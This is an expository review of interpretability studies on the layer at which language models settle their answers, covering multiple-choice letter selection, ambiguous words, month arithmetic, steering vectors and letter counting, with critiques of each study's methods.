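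The hard decision layer is the one where the eventual answer's average rank improves most over the previous layer. (The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, so taken literally it would select the layer where the rank worsens most.) Before this improvement, the average rank is usually close to 2.5, the average for a letter ranked at random. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the eventual answer in Qwen3-4B had an average rank of 2.42 just before layer 25 and 1.01 at layer 25. At that layer it ranked first on 99 of the 100 questions, with eleven layers remaining.

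The table gives the position of this layer in each model and the percentage of questions on which the correct letter ranked first before the layer, at the layer and at the output. QASC is a dataset of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Relative depth | QASC: before, at, output | CommonsenseQA: before, at, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 28, 59, 74 | 24, 63, 80 |
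| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 38, 56, 62 | 45, 68, 76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 31, 70, 72 | 26, 87, 86 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 27, 51, 67 | 30, 56, 72 |

In every model, the largest change comes well before the last tenth of the layers. It comes earlier in the larger models, but with only one model from each family, size may not be the reason.

The layer was the same for nearly all datasets. Both exceptions were on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the change came at layer 23 in Llama and layer 33 in Granite. Llama's accuracy on SuperGPQA was 41 percent at layer 23 and 32 percent at the output. With 100 questions and accuracy this close to chance, the layer is hard to locate reliably. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Llama on similar questions, its hard decision layer on SuperGPQA moved to 18, in line with the other datasets. Fine-tuning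 did not move the layer in any other case, nor did using three or five answer options on QASC.

They conclude that the hard decision layer is a natural property of the architecture. But their fine-tuning was light, and it started from models that could already answer multiple-choice questions. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested Olmo 7B at different points in its original training, using questions that contain their own answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"). Its accuracy rose from near chance to almost 100 percent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The architecture didn't change, so the ability to select the right letter comes from training, and the depth at which a model does this may well come from training too.

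### Accuracy gained after the hard decision layer

The name "hard decision layer" fits Qwen better than the other models. After layer 25, its accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points on any dataset, which is within chance variation for 100 questions. Llama gained another 14 to 17 points after layer 18 on three of the four datasets. On QASC, this gain was about a third of its total improvement. Granite gained 16 points on both QASC and CommonsenseQA.

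On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama's eventual answer had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18. So on many questions another letter still ranked higher at that point, and later layers changed the order.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also describe the middle accuracy figure in two ways, as the accuracy at the hard decision layer and as an average over that layer and all later ones. If it is an average, the accuracy at the hard decision layer could be lower and the jump less abrupt than it looks.

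They nevertheless suggest that one could remove the layers after the hard decision layer, up to 44 percent of Llama, without losing accuracy on multiple-choice tasks. Their own figures contradict this. Without the layers after layer 18, Llama would output the logit lens reading at that layer, which is right 59 percent of the time on QASC, compared with 74 percent for the whole model.

The labels also make a difference. When the researchers replaced A to D with the Roman numerals i to iv, Qwen's largest change was still at layer 25, but its accuracy there was only 57 percent and rose to 77 percent by the output. With letters, accuracy had risen by just 2 percentage points after that layer. The researchers suggest that Roman numerals may be rarer as labels in the training data, and acknowledge that the final layers matter more when the prompt format changes.

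Their evidence is all lens readings, with no interventions. It shows when the letter the model eventually chooses moves ahead of the other three, but that lead can be very small. If the four logits are 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, the first letter ranks first with only 28 percent of the probability shared among the four. Only patching can show whether an earlier state was already enough to determine the answer.

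### Collecting the options before choosing one

A ranking of only the four letters also doesn't show how the model comes to consider those letters. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to rank the whole vocabulary at each layer, testing four models on four tasks with fixed options, including MMLU and sentiment classification. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options rise to the top of the ranking. After that, their order changes until one ends up first. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. The hard decision layer belongs to this later stage, because ranking the four letters only against each other can't show when they rise above the rest of the vocabulary.

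Gupta and colleagues report that the answer options replace the frequent words that top the ranking in the earliest layers. It is less certain that the model really guesses those words. When they read the same early states with the logit lens instead of the tuned lens, rarer tokens dominated, which they attribute to the logit lens's inability to decode early layers. To check whether training had biased the tuned lens, they trained a new one for Pythia with the word "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, so its frequency during the lens's training doesn't explain the pattern. The test doesn't rule out that the lens predicts common words because the early states contain little information.

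Gupta and colleagues also have causal evidence for the two stages of option tasks. They used a source prompt whose answer is the sentiment of a text, "positive" or "negative", and a target prompt containing an MMLU question with the options A to D. They copied the state at the last position from the sentiment prompt into the MMLU prompt, one layer at a time.

After a patch at an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered the MMLU question with one of the four letters. The later layers could still gather the options from the target prompt. After a patch at a layer beyond the transition, the model answered "positive" or "negative", which were not among the question's options. The other models behaved similarly.

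In three of the four models, the switch happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the patch showed that the switch came before that layer. The lens ranked "neutral" among the top words for sentiment, although it was not one of the options, and this delayed the point at which only valid options were on top. This is another case where a state can determine something about the output before a lens reading meets the researchers' threshold for it.

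The patch shows when the format of the answer is fixed, but not when the model chooses the right option, because Gupta and colleagues counted only which set the answer came from. If the text in the source prompt is positive, an output of "negative" still counts as a sentiment answer. The patched state may specify only that the model should reply with a sentiment label, and the model may still have to choose between "positive" and "negative" in later layers. This resembles the translation experiments with Llama 2, in which a patch at layers 12 to 16 transferred the output language but not yet the word's meaning.

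### Patching between prompts with the same letters

Finding the layer where a model selects its answer requires two prompts with the same possible answers but different correct ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues made such pairs by moving the correct option. For example, "yellow" is option A in one version of a question and option B in the other. Because the rest of the task is unchanged, a patch that changes the model's answer from A to B must carry information about which option or letter to select.

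In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching the whole state at the last position did not change the predicted letter at any layer before 24, although layers 22 and 23 had a small effect on one dataset. Patching at layer 24 switched the answer to the letter from the source prompt, and no later layer reversed the switch. Patching individual parts of layer 24 showed that the effect came from its attention part, and almost all of it from a single head.

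In the logit lens, the letter's score increased most at layers 26 and 29, two to five layers after the patch had begun to work. Attention increased the correct letter's lead over the others, while the feed-forward parts mostly raised the scores of all four letters together. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a few layers to turn the information in the state into a higher score for the right token. The late-readout account predicts such a delay.

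Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar step in models from four families. They used questions that the models answered correctly until the prompt included a passage arguing for a wrong option. In their Llama-3 model, one attention head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. Replacing its output with that from the run without the passage raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 47 percentage points. Replacing only the head's attention weights, which determine where it takes information from, accounted for 42 of those points. The head therefore mostly copies whichever option it attends to and does not work out the answer.

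Sun and colleagues also plotted the last-position states along the three directions in which those states varied most. The states for different answers overlapped before this head and formed four separate groups after it, one for each option. The choice may already have been present in other directions, but the abrupt change occurs very close to layer 18, where the letter ranking settles in Llama-3.1-8B. This closeness makes it more likely that the hard decision layer reflects a causal step. The match is approximate, since the two experiments used different questions and may have used different versions of Llama 3 or numbered the layers differently.

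A small group of heads in earlier layers influences which option the layer 17 head attends to. They read the key words of the persuasive passage and change the states at the options, so one option attracts more attention. When Sun and colleagues patched these earlier layers but held the layer 17 head's attention fixed, most of the effect disappeared. The choice that reaches the last position therefore depends on processing elsewhere in the prompt, much as information about the subject does in factual recall.

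### From an option to its letter

The patches described so far don't show whether a state represents an option or its letter. A patched state that changes the model's answer from A to B could represent "the second option" or the token "B".

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated the two by shuffling the labels. The labels might run C, A, D, B, while the text of the options stays in the same order. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on school science questions with ordinary labels to identify the winning option from the model's state at several positions after the last option. They then tested the probes on questions with shuffled labels in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B.

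At the line break after the last option, the probes for the middle layers still identified the position of the winning option but not its new letter. At the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, the probes for the late layers identified the new letter but not the position. So information about the winning option is available before the prompt asks for an answer, and information about its letter appears later in the text and in later layers.

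A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so Wong and colleagues also patched only the directions that the probes relied on. This strongly affected the answer at the final opening bracket, just before the letter, but had almost no effect at the line break after the last option. The information about the winning option that the probes pick up at the line break therefore doesn't control the answer by itself, or at least not through those directions.

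The signals at the individual options do have an effect. At the end of each option, one direction in the state indicates whether that option is right. A probe for this direction, trained on the science questions, also identified the right option in every colour question from the middle layers onward. Wong and colleagues swapped the labels between the source and target prompts, so that the right option might be A in one and C in the other. They then copied the value along this direction from the source's option A to the target's option A, whose text was wrong. This closed 87 percent of the gap between the two runs' logits for the source letter in Llama, and 45 percent in Qwen.

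When they instead copied the value between options with the same text, the effect was close to zero. They interpret this as a sign that the signal is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the right option was already marked as right in both prompts, so the patch changed almost nothing. On either reading, a judgement about each option exists at the option itself, before the end of the prompt, and influences the answer.

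At the last position, the model then has to find the marked option and its letter. Lieberum and colleagues proposed how this could work in their earlier research on Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers. They found heads, which they call content gatherers, that attend from the last position to the text of the correct option. The most prominent is in layer 24. The information these heads collect helps another group, the correct letter heads, attend to the right label and copy it to the output. The most influential of those is in layer 40. Patching 45 attention heads and feed-forward parts together, including the correct letter heads, was enough to recover most of the model's performance.

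Lieberum and colleagues investigated how the correct letter heads identify the right label. For the labels A to D, a signal roughly meaning "the Nth item in the list" explained the heads' behaviour well. For random capital letters, it recovered only a third to a half of the effect. They therefore consider this explanation partial and suspect that some of the mechanism is specific to the letters A to D.

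Wiegreffe and colleagues found that unusual labels can also delay the answer. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate layers first favoured A to D, which were not labels in the prompt. The lens readings switched abruptly to the correct set at layer 29. This time patching gave a matching result, as a state from a prompt with unusual letters clearly transferred its letter only from layer 29 onward. Qwen2.5-1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23 of 28.

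Another of their experiments helps explain the delay. They patched from a prompt with the labels A to D into one with the labels 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position. The key layer was again 29 rather than 24. They suggest that layer 24 may determine the position of the answer, such as "the second option", and layer 29 the symbol used there. If so, Olmo determines the option at about 75 percent depth and the symbol at about 90 percent, on the edge of the final layers. This would be a clear case of late readout, but it is one interpretation of results from a single model.

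*How VLMs Plan What's Next* gives more direct support from vision-language models, where patches transferred a pointer to the answer at earlier layers and the letter itself at later ones. A similar separation between layers could explain why Qwen3-4B gained 20 points after its hard decision layer with Roman numerals but only 2 with letters. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test this explanation with patches.

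### When the answer takes several tokens

An answer letter is a single token, so the model outputs its whole choice in one pass through the layers. An answer such as "New York City" takes several tokens, and each requires its own pass. Gupta and colleagues measured the layer at which each token of a correctly recalled fact first reached the top of the tuned lens ranking. For three-token answers in the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, this was around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third.

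They suggest that the first token is harder because it sets the direction of the answer, and the rest are then easier to predict. The averages for the three tokens come from different sets of 409 to 924 prompts, so they don't follow the same answers throughout. But the top prediction in earlier layers also matched the final prediction more often for the later tokens.

The later tokens may need fewer layers because the model had already planned the whole name when it wrote "New", or just because the words before them make them easy to guess. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is a likely continuation even without the question.

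Gupta and colleagues propose that the first token of such an answer appears later than a single-token answer because the model has to anticipate the tokens that will complete the name. When they repeated the measurement on wrong answers, using another language model to identify where each answer ended, the later tokens still generally appeared in earlier layers than the first, but the first token no longer needed more layers than a single-token answer. Wrong names are long too, so length can't be the only reason for the extra depth. Gupta and colleagues suspect that a wrong fact takes less effort to recall, but they did not test this.

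## Choosing between meanings of a word: whole-state and selective interventions

A language model has to use the surrounding words to interpret an ambiguous word such as "bank". The token is the same in "the steep bank" and "the local bank", so any difference in what the model predicts next must come from the context. It is harder to find when the model settles on a meaning than when it settles on a multiple-choice letter, because the model never outputs the meaning. Researchers can only infer the meaning from the words the model predicts next.

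### The same word in two sentences

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They used homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, and words with a newer meaning that grew out of an older one, such as "mouse", which first meant the animal and later also the computer device.

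The patching experiment required pairs of sentences with the ambiguous word at the same position, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The researchers kept only pairs with clearly different predictions, which left 66 to 86 pairs of homonyms per model and 25 to 36 pairs of the other kind. They then copied the whole state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time and in both directions.

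A patch at "bank" after the last layer can't affect the predictions at later words. Patches in late layers had an almost complete effect, so the results must concern the prediction at the ambiguous word itself, which is the prediction of what follows "The steep bank".

Scott and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. The first is the share of the ten most probable tokens after the patch that are also in the source sentence's top ten. The second is a ratio of two KL divergences:

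$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{patched}} \,\|\, P_{\text{target}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{patched}} \,\|\, P_{\text{source}})}$$

The numerator measures how far the patch has moved the prediction from the target sentence's original one, and the denominator measures how far the patched prediction still is from the source sentence's. A ratio of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a ratio above 1 means the patched prediction is closer to the source's than to the target's original one.

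The ratio has no upper limit, and it grows very fast as the patched prediction approaches the source's. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the source's word has a probability of 90 percent in the source sentence and 10 percent in the target sentence. A patch that raises the 10 percent to 80 percent has a ratio of about 31. A patch that raises it to 89 percent has a ratio of about 3,200, although the prediction is only slightly different.

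### What the late and middle layers show

The table gives the average overlap for homonyms. Where there are two values, they are for the two directions of patching.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 (layers 0–3) | 0.77–0.79 (4–8) | 0.96–0.97 (9–11) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 (0–6) | 0.73–0.78 (7–16) | 0.95–0.96 (17–27) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 (0–14) | 0.66–0.69 (15–48) | 0.95 (49–63) |

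The KL ratio followed the same pattern. In Llama, it rose from 0.05–0.11 in the early layers to 14–24 in the middle layers and 621–677 in the late layers. Words with a newer meaning gave similar results.

The early values may not reflect any effect of the patch. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs with an overlap below 0.4 before patching, so two predictions could already share two or three of their top ten tokens.

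They conclude from the late values that late-layer states determine the output. But a whole-state patch after the last layer always reproduces the source's prediction, so the overlap there is exactly 1 and the KL ratio is infinite. High averages for the late group are therefore not evidence that the last layers choose the meaning. The group is also broad, beginning at about 60 percent depth in Llama.

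Patches in Llama's middle layers, from about 25 to 60 percent depth, are more informative. They moved the overlap nearly two-thirds of the way from its early value to 1, and the KL ratio of 14 or more means that the prediction was already much closer to the source's than to the target's. By the middle layers, then, the state at the word was often enough to determine most of the prediction. The logit lens alone would suggest that the model separates the meanings late, because the lens predictions at the same word differed most between the two sentences in the late layers.

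It is less clear that the patch transferred a meaning. In many pairs, the word changes part of speech, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". A verb like "arm" usually needs an object, so the model may predict "the" after the verb but not after the noun. A patch could therefore change most of the top ten tokens by transferring only the part of speech. "Steep bank" and "local bank" avoid this problem because "bank" is a noun in both, but the patched state may still hold the word "steep", which later layers could use to determine the kind of bank.

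Scott and colleagues also compared the states directly, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). In Qwen, the median distance between the two states of a word rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. So the states became more similar in the late layers while the predictions moved further apart. This fits the late-readout account. But logit lens predictions also tend to become more confident with depth, which could explain the growing gap, since two confident predictions can differ far more than two uncertain ones.

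As a control, they measured the distance for a word such as "cat" between "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers it was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for homonyms, so word order and grammatical role can't explain the whole distance for homonyms. But the two control sentences contain the same words, unlike the homonym sentences, so a stricter control would use a word with one meaning in two unrelated sentences. A few of the homonym pairs also can't show any difference. For example, "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen", and the state there can't depend on later words.

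In a third experiment, the researchers zeroed activations at one layer and measured how much of the difference between the two sentences remained. In Llama's late layers, this reduced the distance between the states by only about 4 percent but the difference between the predictions by 95 percent. In Qwen, the reduction in the difference between predictions fell to about 10 percent near the end. Scott and colleagues could not explain the contrast between the models. Part of it may come from the measure. Some of Llama's late KL divergences were infinite before the ablation, so almost any ordinary value afterwards looks like a total loss of the difference.

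### Connectives and concept hierarchies

Connectives such as "so" and "yet" show how two clauses relate. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which both have 32 layers, on 30 pairs of sentences in which the models had to fill a gap with "able" or "unable". The right word is "able" after "John studied hard, so he was" and "unable" after "John studied hard, yet he was". The connective alone doesn't determine the answer, because the pattern reverses in a sentence about someone who breaks rules, as in "so she was unable to join the team".

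Patches at the connective changed the answer in the early and middle layers but not in higher layers, presumably because the information had already reached later positions. At the last position, whole-state patches in Llama had little effect in the lower layers and began to flip the answer at around layer 15, just under halfway through the model.

Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the higher layers mostly pass the decision on, and that swapping their activations can't reverse the output. The claim about swapping makes sense for patches of the attention output alone, but it can't hold for whole-state patches at the last position. Attention-output patches flipped the answer only in a short range of later middle layers, which suggests that attention brings in the decisive information there and adds little afterwards. The higher layers may still affect the scores, since the attention output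 of layer 22 mostly favoured "able".

The researchers also patched between sentences that had the same connective but differed in whether the first clause contained "not", and found a similar pattern. Patching between "so" and "yet" shows that the state depends on the connective, and adding "not" shows that it depends on what the first clause says. By about halfway through the layers, the last position therefore contains either both pieces of information or the answer that follows from them, but a whole-state patch can't show which.

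Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, used patching to compare specific concepts with general ones in six models. They took the state at the noun in a sentence such as "A round bread with a hole is called Bagel", inserted it at "cherry" in "The color of a cherry is", and measured how much the score of "brown" rose. For each concept, they calculated an average layer from the five layers with the largest effects. Specific concepts had a lower average layer than the general concept above them in 61 to 78 percent of comparisons for most combinations of model and category. Across all combinations, the figure ranged from 22 percent for trees in Llama-2-7B to 89 percent for trees in Gemma-2-9B. The comparison uses different nouns for specific and general concepts, so it doesn't show that a model reading "bagel" identifies a bagel first and bread later. It also doesn't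 show whether the final layers choose either concept, because it measures only their relative order.

### Changing only the predicted month

Researchers can test whether a state holds an answer or only the information needed to compute it by changing just the part of the state that differs between answers. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, did this with calendar questions such as "Four months from May is". Twelve starting months and twelve intervals gave 144 prompts. Comparing only the logits of the twelve months, they found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 95 percent correctly, Mistral 7B 85 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B 70 percent.

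The researchers steer the models at two places. The input-side intervention changes the state at "May". To make that state more like "June", they average the states at "June" over all prompts that contain it, subtract the average for "May", and add the difference. The output-side intervention works the same way at the last position, but groups the prompts by the month the model predicts. To move an answer from September to October, it adds the average state for October predictions minus the average for September predictions.

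The output-side vector largely excludes the ingredients of the sum. Each answer can arise in twelve ways, for example September from "four months from May" or "three months from June". Suppose the state at the last position is a sum of three parts, one for the starting month $\alpha$, one for the interval $\beta$ and one for the answer $\gamma$:

$$h = a(\alpha) + b(\beta) + c(\gamma)$$

Among the prompts with the answer September, every starting month and every interval occurs exactly once. The same is true for October, so the averages of $a$ and $b$ are equal in the two groups and cancel out:

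$$\bar{h}_{\text{October}} - \bar{h}_{\text{September}} = c(\text{October}) - c(\text{September})$$

If the state contained only the starting month and the interval as separate parts, this vector would be zero. A whole-state patch would still transfer the answer, as in the experiment that added days to a day of the week. The cancellation is only approximate when a model makes mistakes, so it works better for Llama than for Qwen.

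In all three models, the input-side intervention worked better in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and the output-side intervention worked better in the last third. In a model with 32 layers, the switch would be at about layer 21. Steering the interval instead of the starting month also worked in the earlier layers, so the result doesn't depend on the input and the answer both being months.

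### Direction, length and late token formation

Haim and McNamee then tested whether the direction or the length of the state vector carries the predicted month. In one intervention, they turned the state to point in the average direction for the new month and kept its original length. In another, they kept the direction and changed only the length. Changing the direction at the last position shifted the prediction when they did it in the last third of the layers. Changing the length had no effect at any layer or position.

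They found a related pattern in ordinary text. Using sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they measured how strongly the angle between two passages' states at the fourth token from the end correlated with the difference between the model's predictions. For text in its normal order, the correlation was absent in the early layers and clearly positive in the later phase. Straight-line distance, which also depends on the states' lengths, showed no stable relationship. They propose that in the later layers, a state's direction encodes which tokens the model predicts, while its length encodes details of the context that don't determine the prediction.

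Part of this follows from the architecture. The final normalization removes differences in length, so after the last layer, changing only the length must fail, and copying the full direction from another run must reproduce that run's output. The direction test is also less selective than the first experiment, since it replaces everything about the state except its length. It failed at every layer when applied at the input month. This is surprising because in Agarwal's experiments with facts, replacing the whole state at a country's name changed the answer in most cases, and the states for two country names are unlikely to differ only in length.

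The added vectors are also bound to work after the last layer. There, every state in the October group has a higher score for "October" than for "September", and every state in the September group has the reverse, so the difference between the group averages must favour "October", leaving normalization aside. As with whole-state patches, the useful evidence is how early the intervention starts to work.

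The selective result is stronger evidence because the intervention can transfer less information. Adding the October vector leaves the rest of the target's state in place, including whatever it contains about May and the number four. If the answer still moves to October, the later layers must be responding to something specific to the predicted month. Together with the weak effect in earlier layers, this is good evidence that the state at the last position begins to directly support a particular token only after about two-thirds of the layers.

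That still doesn't mean the model chose the concept late. In these prompts, the month and the English word for it always occur together, so the vector could represent either. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in French. If the vector from the English prompts changed the answer from "septembre" to "octobre", it would represent the month and not just the English token. Translation experiments with Llama 2 have shown that a patch can change the concept without changing the output language.

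The model may also identify the month at another position and then pass it on. It has already read "Four" when it reads "May", so it could do the calculation at "May". The input-side results give some evidence against a very early calculation. Every starting month leads to every answer once, so the input-side vector contains little of any finished answer, and its effect suggests that the model was still using the starting month well into the stack. On this evidence, the model may finish the calculation about two-thirds of the way through its layers, which is late but well before the last tenth.

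### Present but not aligned with the output

Steering sometimes fails even when a classifier can find the relevant information in a state. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tries to predict when this happens with two measures at each layer. The first is how often the logit lens ranks the correct answer first. The second is how often the correct answer ranks first after a small neural network, or probe, corrects the state and the model's own unembedding decodes the result. The probe is trained on 80 percent of the prompts.

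Billa distinguishes three cases. If the probe cannot detect the concept at a layer, the model does not yet represent it there, and no steering method can work. If the probe detects the concept but the logit lens does not, the concept is present but not aligned with the output, so simple steering with a difference between averages fails. If both detect it, this simple steering should work.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0.

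| Task | Example and answer | Probe accuracy above 50% from | Lens accuracy above 10% from | Highest lens accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," → "Thursday" | layer 1 | layer 19 | 71% |
| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" → "France" | layer 7 | layer 22 | 28% |
| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" → "7" | layer 11 | layer 21 | 69% |
| Word changes | "The opposite of hot is" → "cold" | layer 19 | layer 18 | 51% |
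| Analogies | "hot is to cold as big is to" → "small" | layer 20 | layer 17 | 45% |

Steering at the middle layer (layer 13), a common choice in practice, raised the probability of the intended answer by at most 0.6 percentage points in any of the five tasks. When Billa searched all the layers, the best one raised it by 8 to 35 points. In a separate test, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 22 made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 did not change its text. OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, also switched to Paris when steered at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

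Billa also tested 24 pairs of opposing answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", in five models. Steering was more effective for pairs where the lens was more accurate at its best layer, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detected and that steering barely affected. Excluding the pairs whose lens accuracy stayed below 10 percent lowered the correlation to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but it remained above 0.8 in the other three.

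A linear classifier could separate prompts with the intended answer from the rest more than 93 percent of the time at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect.

The middle regime resembles the late-readout account, but it doesn't establish that the model has already chosen the answer, because a trained probe may compute the answer itself. In the weekday example, a state from layer 1 could contain little more than "Wednesday", and the probe could learn that "Thursday" follows. The answer may then be "present" only in the sense that the state contains the information needed to work it out. Billa states that the probe was more than 70 percent accurate at layer 15 in all five tasks, but this is not true of word changes and analogies, where accuracy did not pass 50 percent until layers 19 and 20 and never reached 70 percent. For those two tasks, there is little evidence that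 the answer was present in the middle layers.

Simple steering can work even before a concept aligns with the output. In the toy model with six layers, the difference between the average Paris and Rome states after layer 3 is (4, 0). Adding it to the Rome state of (−2, 0) gives (2, 0), and layer 6 then produces "Paris". The logit lens can't distinguish the two cities at layer 3, but steering succeeds because a later layer converts the difference into a token. A lack of alignment alone therefore doesn't explain the failures in Gemma. Gemma may represent the answer in a form that a difference between averages doesn't capture, as Billa proposes, or the answer may not yet have reached the position where the model makes its prediction.

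A whole-state patch at the same layer would help separate these explanations. If it transferred "France" where steering failed, the last position would already contain enough information to produce the answer. If both failed, the later layers would probably still be getting that information from elsewhere in the prompt. In Agarwal's experiments with facts, patches at the last position did not work until 63 to 89 percent depth, so steering at the middle layer may come too early.

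## Counting letters: correct answers suppressed in late layers

Late correction introduces a mistake when the final layers suppress a correct answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why small language models fail to count the letters in a word.

### The counting task

A typical prompt is "The number of p's in apple is", and the correct next token is "2". The task is difficult because the model receives tokens, not letters, so it must have learned in training how the tokens of "apple" are spelled.

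Datta and colleagues filled several such templates with dictionary words to make 10,000 prompts, split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, and an instruction-trained version of each. The models had to give the count as their next token, so they could not spell out the word first.

The base models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Most of the instruction-trained versions alternated between "1" and "2", with about 40 percent accuracy.

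### Detecting the count in earlier layers

To see whether the models represent the count at all, Datta and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer to read the count from the residual stream. They tested the probes on words outside the training data, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing the count for each word. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate in most layers of every model, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was consistently below 80 percent at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

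The probes don't establish Datta and colleagues' conclusion that the models frequently compute the right answer but fail to express it. Like Billa's probes, they may compute the answer themselves, here from the spelling of the word. They also had to recognize words without the letter, which the counting task left out, so their accuracy isn't directly comparable with the models'. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, describe high probe accuracy as often a low bar. They consider high accuracy with the logit lens more meaningful, because it shows that the answer lies along a direction that the model itself decodes.

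### From "apple" to the wrong answer

Datta and colleagues also used the logit lens, on about 100 prompts that each model answered wrongly. At each step they measured the gap between the model's eventual answer and the correct one:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points on average. In the last layer, the attention part widened it by 9 points and the feed-forward part by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward part accounted for almost the whole effect, widening the gap by 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call these parts negative components and report the same pattern in the larger and instruction-trained models.

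For "apple", a probe can read "2" from Qwen's state at the end of the word. Many attention heads carry information about the word and the letter to the last position, though none has a strong and consistent effect on its own. The last two layers then favour "1", which Qwen outputs.

The table shows the last part of this process. It uses the average increases in the gap, but the probabilities are made up, starting at 20 percent for each number.

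| Stage | Gap | "1" and "2" if the correct count loses probability | "1" and "2" if both gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second-to-last feed-forward part | 0 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| After it | 4 | 22%, 18% | 25%, 21% |
| After the last attention part | 13 | 27%, 14% | 40%, 27% |
| After the last feed-forward part | 21 | 31%, 10% | 55%, 34% |

In the last column, the correct count becomes more probable at every stage, but "1" gains more. The gap is the same in both columns, so we can't tell from it whether a component suppresses the correct count or only promotes a competitor. The gap also had to end up positive, because the average includes only wrong answers.

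The paper also reports that Qwen's final layer raises the probability of its usual answer by about 30 percent, which gives a clue to the last column. If this means 30 percentage points, measured on the same prompts, the correct count's probability must also have risen by about 13 points in that layer, because the gap between the two widened by only 17.

The patching experiments offer limited support for suppression. Datta and colleagues copied states from prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" into prompts that asked about another letter or word. They used only pairs in which the correct count scored above the average of its rivals in the source run, so these tests provide little evidence about the prompts the models fail on. Inserting the source-run output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made the source's correct answer less likely, a negative effect of 10 to 15 percent.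 Datta and colleagues place this head in the final layer but label it layer 32, although the model has 36 layers.

They did not test whether the models count correctly once the negative components are removed, and they tested no other remedy. They also don't report how often the correct count ranked first before the last two layers, so the results fit late resolution at least as well as late correction. The last position may have received only weak information about the letters, and the final layers may then have settled on a default answer. If Qwen counted well with its negative components disabled, that would be much better evidence that it had computed the correct count and later layers suppressed it.

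### Components that oppose the leading answer

Several years earlier, researchers had found components that work against a model's prediction. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the most likely token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained in detail one such component, an attention head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small.

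Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. A later attention head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more probable. When McDougall and colleagues restricted the head to this function, it kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions.

It is also one of the two heads that make the correct name less likely in Zhang and Nanda's sentences about John and Mary, because that name appears earlier in the text. A component can therefore make the right answer less likely in a narrow task and still improve the model's predictions overall. The same could be true of the negative components in counting.

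Copy suppression also complicates ablation. If a researcher removes the name movers, which promote the correct name, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the compensation in this task to the two suppressing heads.

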